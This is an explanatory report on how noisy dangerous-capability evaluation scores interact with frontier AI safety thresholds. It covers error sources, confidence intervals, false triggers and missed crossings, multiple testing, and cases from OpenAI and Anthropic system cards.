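# Noisy evaluation scores and capability thresholds: false triggers, missed crossings and the statistics of first passage

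## What a capability threshold is and how a trigger can go wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would make serious harm easier, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and increasingly while they are still training it. Usually the model works through a fixed set of tasks, a program or a human expert grades each attempt, and the score is the share of tasks the model solved. The biological tests outlined in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follow five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include troubleshooting the laboratory work. In a typical cyber test, the model gets software with a known flaw and has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take unauthorised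 control of the machine.

These scores matter because several companies have promised to act on them. A scaling policy, or frontier safety policy, is a company's public account of which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections it will have in place once a model acquires them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Other companies later published their own policies. The elements these policies share include a timetable for testing and an intention not to underestimate what a model can do, according to METR's *Common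 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Each policy centres on a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, defines this as a level of capability fixed in advance. When a model reaches it, the existing safeguards leave meaningfully more risk than before, and the developer has to move to stronger ones. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has reached that level, so the developer has to judge from evaluation scores.

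### How the main policies turn scores into decisions

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of how scores lead to decisions. It tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, called High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Each threshold is a description of what a model can do. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only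 a high-level goal.

OpenAI runs a suite of automated tests on every covered model before deployment. For each test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that signals that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teamers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. The group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

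OpenAI tests its models when certain events occur rather than on a fixed schedule. These events are the external release of a frontier model, a substantial jump in what its agents can do (including agents it uses only internally), and a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning. The number of times OpenAI compares a score with a threshold therefore depends on how often these events occur.

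This framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still classifying models under it in September 2026. OpenAI told reporters in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The aim, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is to bring the company's safeguards together across training and deployment. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If that becomes the rule, there will be more checks, because training runs will need them as well as releases.

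Anthropic's thresholds are further from any score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four of them:

- AI that significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.
- AI that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon of this kind.
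- AI that people rely on so heavily, and with so much access to sensitive assets, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with grave later consequences.
- AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams in key fields, which for now Anthropic assesses only for AI research itself.

These definitions contain no test results. Anthropic writes that "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it has moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards reasoned arguments about risk. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose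 significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

A threshold defined in words can also change without any change in the models. Anthropic redefined or clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026, revised the one for novel weapons in May, and returned to the automated research threshold in July, saying it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model with the same scores could meet a threshold under one wording but not another.

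Google DeepMind distinguishes a capability threshold from the test score that triggers a response. The thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, called Critical Capability Levels, are also descriptions of what a model could enable, in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. In the 2025 versions of the framework, the company pairs these levels with early warning evaluations, which it runs regularly on its strongest models. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, a score chosen to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, and governance councils inside Google DeepMind and Google review it.

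The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It does not list capability levels. Companies that sign its safety chapter define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. They carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and lighter evaluations at points they choose, such as after a given amount of computation or time. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the process. The AI Act itself presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can count these operations or at least estimate them closely, but they do not measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published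 on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit the EU code and Californian law, uses such compute thresholds, but OpenAI's own capability thresholds do not depend on them.

These policies mostly define their thresholds in words and set numerical cutoffs for the individual tests that serve as evidence. The main exceptions are the thresholds for the speed of AI progress, where both Anthropic and OpenAI include a multiple in the definition. For the other thresholds, somebody has to translate a phrase such as "significantly help" into a score on a particular set of tasks, and that translation can be wrong before anyone runs a test.

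### What one score is made of

Suppose the developer has made the translation, so that a model's capability and its test scores sit on one scale. Call each score a reading, and each occasion on which someone compares a reading with a line a look. The reading at look number *k* is then

*reading = true level + shared error + independent error*, or *Yₖ = Xₖ + b + eₖ*.

The true level *Xₖ* is the capability the model has under stated test conditions. The definition includes these conditions because the same model can do more with better tools. For its tests, OpenAI specifies the strongest system settings, a variant of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might eventually get the model to do.

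Independent error, *eₖ*, varies from one look to the next. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on another. Shared error, *b*, repeats at every look for as long as the set-up stays the same, and it can push the score in either direction. OpenAI faced a possible case of upward shared error in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. But the vulnerabilities were public and may have been in the model's training data. Rerunning the test would not have helped, because any answers Astra had already seen could have raised its score every time. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra still did far better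 than its predecessor on this version, which is much stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

Shared error that lowers scores comes mostly from under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out what the model can do. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of substantially understating the model's capabilities was low. Translating a threshold from words into too high a score has the same effect. If the dangerous capability begins at 50 points but the developer sets the threshold at 60, every reading is in effect ten points too low.

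How many readings share an error depends on which parts of the testing stay the same. An unrepresentative set of tasks distorts the readings of every model that takes the test. Poor prompting may distort every run of one model but not affect the next, if the testers have learned to prompt better by then.

The developer acts when a reading reaches the trigger line, *c*. The policy's threshold, *L*, is the level at which stronger safeguards are really needed. The two can coincide, or the developer can put *c* lower, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, and the distance *L − c* is then the safety margin. If the independent error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the chance that a single look sets off the trigger is

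*P(Yₖ ≥ c) = 1 − Φ((c − Xₖ − b) / σ)*,

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. Some invented numbers show what this does. Let the threshold and the trigger line both stand at 60, with *σ* at 2 points. One model has a true level of 57, safely below, but a few leaked tasks add 2 points to each of its readings. They scatter around 59, and a single look sets off the trigger 31% of the time. Another model has a true level of 62, above the threshold, but poor prompting costs it 5 points. Its readings scatter around 57, and a single look catches it only 7% of the time.

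If the testers run everything a hundred times and average the results, the standard deviation falls to 0.2. The weaker model then almost never sets off the trigger, but neither does the stronger model, which is the dangerous one. Averaging reduces the independent error but not the shared error, so the developer becomes more certain of a wrong answer about the stronger model.

### Two ways to be wrong

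At any look there are two possible states of the model and two possible decisions.

| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **True level below the threshold** | Correct clearance | False trigger |
| **True level at or above the threshold** | Missed crossing | Correct trigger, perhaps late |

A false trigger occurs when the rule triggers while the true capability level is still below the threshold. A missed crossing occurs when the true level is at or above the threshold but the rule has not flagged it. OpenAI was referring to both errors when it wrote that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of triggers that are correct, and recall is the share of real crossings that set off a trigger. OpenAI's framework has no target figure for either. With a fixed test, lowering the score that sets off a trigger catches more crossings but also causes more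 false triggers.

A trigger is false if the model's true capability is below the threshold, even if the developer's decision was reasonable. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. The company could therefore act on a trigger without claiming that the capability was present. If the true level was in fact lower, the trigger was still false, but it was an error the company had knowingly accepted. Similarly, a developer that adds a safety margin accepts some early triggers so that the warning comes in time, and these also count as false.

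A developer can decide that a model has not crossed a threshold and still carry out part of the response to a crossing. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one that a crossing would have required.

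False triggers also get more scrutiny than missed crossings. Under OpenAI's procedure, a high score can lead to a deep dive, in which experts may discover that the alarm was false. If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. The group can still investigate, but the scores give it no reason to. A false trigger therefore has a fair chance of being discovered within weeks, while a missed crossing can go unnoticed until a later test or an incident reveals it.

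### Three different times

When people say that a model "crosses the threshold", they may mean any of three moments. The true crossing is the time at which the true level first reaches *L*. The first reading above the line is the first look at which *Yₖ* reaches *c*. The confirmed crossing is the time at which the developer concludes, with more evidence, that the model has the capability. Detection delay is the time from the true crossing to the trigger. The first reading above the line can come before the true crossing, either because of error or because the developer deliberately set the line low. Confirmation may then follow much later or never.

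Astra is the clearest public example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Before this was confirmed, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. In later tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. In a hardened operating system, it went from an account without privileges to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to which it has given that designation.

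The August alarm rested on a body of results and expert opinion, and OpenAI has not named a particular score that tipped the decision, so "first reading above the line" describes the case only loosely. The dates of the alarm and the confirmation are known, but the true crossing happened at an unknown point in Astra's training, perhaps days or weeks before the evaluations, and no later test can recover when. The detection delay is therefore missing from the public record even in a case where the procedure worked. Estimating it requires assumptions about how fast the true level was rising and how noisy each reading was.

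## How much noise one evaluation score carries

The number of tasks in a test limits how precise its score can be. Suppose a model attempts each of *N* tasks once and has a chance *p* of solving a task picked at random. Each result counts as 1 or 0 and has variance *p(1 − p)*. Averaging *N* independent results divides the variance by *N*, so the standard error of the score, meaning its typical distance from *p*, is

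*SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)*.

For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.5 with 400. A score of 50% on a 50-task test is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 64%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Evan Miller recommended the standard error formula to AI evaluators in a 2024 paper on error bars. It combines two sources of error, the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, and the difference between them matters when a developer tests again.

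### Why more runs on the same tasks stop helping

Some tasks are harder than others. Let *pᵢ* be the model's chance of solving task *i*, so that *p* is the average of the *pᵢ*. The between-task variance, *B*, is the variance of the *pᵢ*. The within-task variance, *W*, is the average of *pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)*, and it is large when the model often solves a task on one run and fails it on the next. *B* equals the average of *pᵢ²* minus *p²*, and *W* equals *p* minus the average of *pᵢ²*, so the two add up to *p(1 − p)*. If the model attempts each task *m* times, the standard error becomes

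*SE = √(B/N + W/(N·m))*.

Repeating the tasks reduces only the second term, the variance between attempts at the same task. With 50 tasks, a pass rate of 50% and the variance split equally between the two terms, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points after one run and 5.2 after ten, and more runs can't bring it below 5.0. If the testers instead make those 500 attempts on 500 different tasks, the error falls to 2.2 points.

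In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With only 50 similar tasks, the median standard deviation would be about 4.7 points.

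The variation remained at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic. Part of the cause is that rounding and the grouping of requests on the hardware differ from run to run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical, and then the wording diverged. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

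This inconsistency is often concentrated in part of a test. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model through 32 coding scenarios five times. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The score on a single long task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in commercial software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

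The measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues also show how much of the variance comes from differences between runs. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. For that pass rate and 500 tasks, the first formula gives a standard deviation of 2.15 points, so run-to-run variation makes up about a quarter of the variance. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, with the other scaffold, it makes up about half. These shares are rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about 25%.

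Whether the between-task part counts as error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy but is right for generalized accuracy. NIST also found that tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from each source. Models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but performance differed more between questions on one set, while answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the other, so rerunning the test reduces the noise more on the second set.

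A capability threshold nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, which is a model's success rate on a kind of task rather than on the particular tasks in a test. The choice between the two can change whether a model appears to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) describes a test on 45 SWE-bench problems that would each take a person more than an hour. The threshold was 50%, averaged over ten trials, and the model solved 21.24 problems on average, or 47%. If run-to-run variation makes up a quarter of the variance, as it did for Devstral-2, the standard error for those 45 problems is about 1.2 points, and the model was fairly clearly below the threshold. For software problems of that length in general, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the model's true success rate could well be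 above 50%.

Run-to-run variation is independent between evaluations, but evaluations share the error from the choice of tasks for as long as the developer keeps the same tasks. Two models can still be compared fairly well on the same tasks, because tasks that are unusually hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so much of this shared error cancels. The error does not cancel when a score is compared with a fixed threshold, unless the threshold is based on the results of people who did the same tasks.

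### Grouped tasks and small tests

The formulas so far assume that success on one task carries no information about success on another beyond the model's overall ability. Tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one text or several steps in handling one virus, and a model that misunderstands the text or the virus tends to fail the whole group. The remedy that Miller proposed is a clustered standard error:

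*SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/N²) · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ))*.

Here *yᵢ* is the result on task *i*, *ȳ* is the overall score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks within the same group. If results within groups tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With groups of equal size *g* and a correlation *r* between results in a group, the variance is multiplied by about *1 + (g − 1)r*. A score from fifty tasks in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3, has a standard error of 10.5 points instead of 7.1, about the same as a score from 23 independent tasks.

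The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is less reliable on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked these intervals on 80,000 simulated tests with known true pass rates and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the clustered formula were also too narrow when there were few questions.

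The normal approximation is least accurate near 0% and 100%, where the estimated standard error shrinks toward zero. In Anthropic's cyber tests, Opus 4.6 solved five of seven challenges in exploiting insecure software, which gives a usual 95% interval from 38% to an impossible 105%. It solved all six reverse-engineering challenges, which gives an interval with no width, even though six successes don't prove that the model would never fail.

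Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. It contains every true rate consistent with the observed score, with the standard error calculated separately for each one. For the two sets of challenges it gives 36% to 92% and 61% to 100%. They found that a simple Bayesian method, which starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely and updates on the results, worked equally well. The choice of method matters most for tests meant to show that a capability is absent. If a model fails all 20 tasks in such a test, the usual interval contains only zero, but both better methods give intervals that extend to 16%.

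When tasks are grouped within larger groups, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends fitting one statistical model to all levels at once, from single attempts up to whole domains. The model pulls estimates for poorly measured groups towards those for similar groups. The method comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where solving a single task in an advanced test can cost hundreds of dollars and testers may have fewer than 20 results to work with.

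In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is 78%, mainly because there were so many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate weights the two domains equally and gives about 66%, halfway between the two scores. If the threshold were 70%, the same answers would count as a crossing under one analysis but not the other. More runs would not settle which analysis is right, so the developer has to decide in advance how much each domain counts.

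The main objection to Bayesian methods is that the analyst has to choose a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the choice is at least open to criticism, and that the data can easily overturn a mild prior. With very few results, though, the prior still affects the estimate, so a developer could in principle tilt a close result by choosing the prior after seeing the scores. Some evidence suggests that the approach helps when data are scarce. In a later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a method that resamples whole groups of tasks.

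### Errors from graders, baselines, computers and tools

None of these formulas covers mistakes in the set-up of the test. One kind of grader error is inconsistency, which adds independent error and seems to be fairly small. In the repeated runs in *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the variance in the score came from whether the agent reached a formally verified solution. Even if inconsistent grading caused all the rest, its standard deviation would be only about 0.6 points.

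A grader that is consistently wrong is a bigger problem, because every score shares the error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used coding test, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If all of those tasks rejected correct solutions, no model could score above about 70%.

Developers may discover such faults only after they have used the scores. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was its first model to cross the lower lines on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology problems. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, left out the set because of new concerns about how its tasks were specified and scored. Anthropic added that the evaluations it dropped had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments.

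When one language model grades another, testers can have people check a sample of the grades and use the results to correct the statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers such corrections and warns that running statistics on raw judge scores is still common. The UK AI Security Institute uses Bayesian models that estimate the quality of the automated graders along with the performance of the model being tested.

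The line itself may be wrong too, especially when it comes from human performance. On a test of practical virology questions, Anthropic sets the line at 22.1%, the average score of a group of experts, and gives no interval for it. Uncertainty in that line hardly matters for Mythos Preview, which scored 57.4%. It could matter more on a task in which models design RNA sequences, where Anthropic sets one of its lines at the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. With so few people, sampling error alone could put this line anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the population they came from. An error in the line applies in full to every model that the developer compares with it.

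A change in judgement can move a threshold by more than sampling error moves a score. In another of Anthropic's tests, biologists write a laboratory protocol with a model's help, and graders count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains. Anthropic first set the threshold at an average of 4.5 failures. In the Opus 4.6 card, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it said better reflected how hard it is to carry out a protocol in practice. Participants who used Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old threshold but is far above the new one.

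The computers that run a test also affect the score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. The engineers kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only how much memory and processing power each task could use. At the strictest setting, the system shut down any task as soon as it exceeded its limit, and 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons. Without a cap, technical failures fell to 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

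Only part of that gain came from removing technical faults. Allowing up to three times the recommended resources prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. With still more resources, it could install large software packages and try approaches that need a lot of memory, which in effect made the test easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

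Scores measured on the same configuration share infrastructure error, which can shift abruptly when a developer changes its computers between models. Part of the error may instead vary independently between runs. Anthropic noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured the effect. Technical problems can also reduce the number of tasks in a test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its models o3 and o4-mini. A model's score on all 500 could lie anywhere in a range of 4.6 percentage points, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

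Prompting and tools can make a much larger difference than these effects. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved about 64% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and about 35% with a more elaborate one. Changing only the temperature raised DeepSWE-preview's score from 20% to 31%. On a task that involves speeding up code, Anthropic measured a 190-fold speedup for Opus 4.6 with its standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The threshold corresponding to 40 hours of expert work was a 300-fold speedup, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model crossed it. Under-elicitation of this kind is a shared error as long as the testers keep the same set-up.

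### Scores close to the line

With this much uncertainty, a single score just above or below a threshold is weak evidence. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% threshold, where hardly anyone would consider a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous. They suggest using probabilities instead. If a model solves 26 of 50 tasks and the threshold is 50%, the simple Bayesian method described above gives a probability of about 61% that its true success rate is above the threshold. A developer can then decide what probability is high enough to act on, but the 61% doesn't account for any errors in the set-up.

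One of Anthropic's evaluations tests whether a model can plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as a sign of notable capability. On the first of two such tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as above the benchmark and as "narrowly beating" the earlier model.

Suppose the two scores have independent errors, each with standard error *s*. Their difference then has a standard error of *√2 · s*, and it must be at least 1.96 times that to be significant at the 5% level. For a difference of 0.02 to be significant, *s* can be at most *0.02 / (1.96 · √2)*, or about 0.007. A pass-or-fail test would need about 3,000 independent tasks to be that precise, by the formula at the start.

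The calculation is only indicative because it assumes average scores, whereas Anthropic reported the best of five attempts for Opus 4.6, which pushes scores upwards, and did not change the evaluation for Mythos Preview. Results for older models also suggest that 0.02 is a small difference on this task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.845, although Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date. Either the newer model was worse at this task, or scores on it vary by several hundredths for reasons unrelated to capability.

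The other evaluation, Internal suite 2, consists of small AI research projects and has a threshold of 0.6. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 and Mythos Preview scored 0.65. The table shows how small the standard error would have to be for each score to differ significantly from its threshold.

| Evaluation and model | Score | Line | Largest standard error at which the gap is significant |
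|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task, Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Virology task, Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Internal suite 2, Opus 4.5 | 0.604 | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Internal suite 2, Opus 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Internal suite 2, Mythos Preview | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.026 |

An ordinary test might reach only the last of these levels of precision. The suite would need about 350 tasks to reach it if they were independent, equally weighted and scored pass or fail. The suite allows partial credit, which would reduce that number, but it also weights tasks unequally, which would increase it.

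The meaning of a score near a threshold also depends on the purpose of the test. Internal suite 2 is a rule-out test. A score clearly below 0.6 would show that a model cannot do the work of an entry-level researcher, while a higher score means only that the model needs closer scrutiny. Scores of 0.604 and 0.596 would therefore mean much the same, since neither is clearly below 0.6. The virology task has two thresholds. A score below 0.50 rules the capability out, a score above 0.80 counts as positive evidence for it, and anything in between requires further evaluation. The difference between 0.79 and 0.81 therefore moved the result from one category to another, though that difference may have been pure chance.

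Neither result mattered much, because Anthropic already applied safeguards against biological misuse to both models and did not use the suite's scores to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for automated research. The text of the Mythos Preview card gives no standard error or confidence interval for any of these scores. For the RNA design task, however, Anthropic plotted each model's eight attempts individually, which shows how much they varied. It could probably do the same for its AI research tests. It ran each of them 30 times for Opus 4.6 but in most cases published only the highest score.

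## False triggers when a model below the threshold is tested many times

Repeating a test can make a false alarm quite likely, even if one is rare on any single occasion. Suppose a model's true level stays fixed below the threshold, the trigger line is exactly at the threshold, and the developer acts on the first reading to reach the line. Every trigger is then false. A fixed level is a fair assumption for minor updates, or for saved versions of a model (snapshots) near the end of its training, but not for a series of rapidly improving models. Repeated tests can add up quickly. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model than Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it generally evaluates several snapshots during training as well as the version it intends to release.

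### Repeated looks with one test

Let *d* be the distance from the true level up to the line, measured in standard errors of one reading. With normal errors and no shared error, the formula for a single look becomes

*p = 1 − Φ(d)*.

The look produces no trigger with probability *1 − p*. If the errors are independent, *K* looks in a row produce no trigger with probability *(1 − p)ᴷ*, so the chance of at least one false trigger is

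*1 − (1 − p)ᴷ*.

| Distance below the line | One look | Ten looks | Fifty looks | Average wait for the first false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% | 6 looks |
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 21% | 68% | 44 looks |
| 3 standard errors | 0.13% | 1.3% | 6.5% | 741 looks |

A model two standard errors below the threshold has a 2.3% risk of a false trigger at each look, which grows to about one in five over ten looks. Halving the number of looks would cut that risk to about 11%, but moving the model one standard error further below the threshold would cut the ten-look risk by a factor of 15. If the threshold is 50%, a model two standard errors below it solves about 36% of tasks like those on a 50-task test, or about 45% on a 400-task test. These figures assume new tasks at every look, because otherwise part of the error repeats.

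The wait in the last column follows a geometric distribution, so the first false trigger comes at look *k* with probability *(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · p*, and the average wait is *1/p*. Individual waits vary widely. At two standard errors the average is 44 looks, yet half of all developers in that position would have a false trigger within about 30. The distribution is also memoryless, so as long as the errors are independent, a developer that has gone 40 looks without a false trigger is as likely to have one at the next look as it was at the first.

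### Several tests at once

Developers seldom rely on one test. If they use *M* tests, each with its own threshold and each able to set off the trigger, a false trigger has *M · K* chances to occur instead of *K*. Five tests with ten looks each give 50 chances, and a model two standard errors below every threshold then has a 68% probability of at least one false trigger. The average wait for a false trigger falls from 44 looks with one test to 9 with five.

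A single high score doesn't usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weigh it with other evidence. The 68% is therefore the chance that such a group will see at least one false trigger, and the chance that it will make a wrong decision should be much lower.

A rule that requires success on every part of a test is much less likely to give a false trigger. One of Anthropic's biological evaluations asks a model to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic counts the result as a low-level concern only if the model meets all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on at least one screening method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, and only once. If a model had a 10% chance of a lucky pass on each pathogen, a rule that accepted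 any one pass would give a false trigger 65% of the time, while the rule that requires all ten would almost never give one. However, the stricter rule would also miss a model that could dependably handle nine of the ten pathogens.

The standard correction for repeated testing is to raise the trigger score. To keep the overall risk of a false trigger at 5% across *K* independent tests, each test can have a risk of only *1 − 0.95^(1/K)*. The trigger score must then be 1.64 standard errors above the model's true level for one test, 2.57 for ten tests, and 3.08 for fifty. Raising the trigger score also makes a real crossing harder to detect.

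Comparing more models raises the chance of a false result in the same way. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Four models make six pairs, and with a 5% error rate for each pair, the formula gives a 26% chance of at least one false difference. The rate in 2,000 simulated runs was lower, at 19%, because the comparisons overlap, so a lucky score for one model affects all three pairs that include it. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, reduced the rate to 4.2%.

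Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the fifteen pairwise differences were significant when tested individually, but only three were still significant after the correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another defensible method.

### What happens when looks share their error

Looks at the same model with the same tasks overlap even more. In the extreme case where all the error comes from the choice of tasks and none from run-to-run variation, every look gives the same score. If the model's true score is two standard errors below the threshold, the chance of a false trigger is then 2.3% however often the developer looks, but in that 2.3% of cases every score is above the threshold.

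Real tests fall somewhere in between. On the 50-task test described earlier, if the variance is split equally between the choice of tasks and run-to-run variation, each contributes a standard error of 5 points. If a developer happens to pick a set of tasks that is two standard errors too easy, a model with a true success rate of 43% would score around 53% and cross a 50% line in roughly three runs out of four.

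The correlation *ρ* between two readings is the share of their error variance that they have in common. When one model is rerun on fixed tasks, *ρ* is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, which was about three quarters for Devstral-2 and about half for DeepSWE-preview. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

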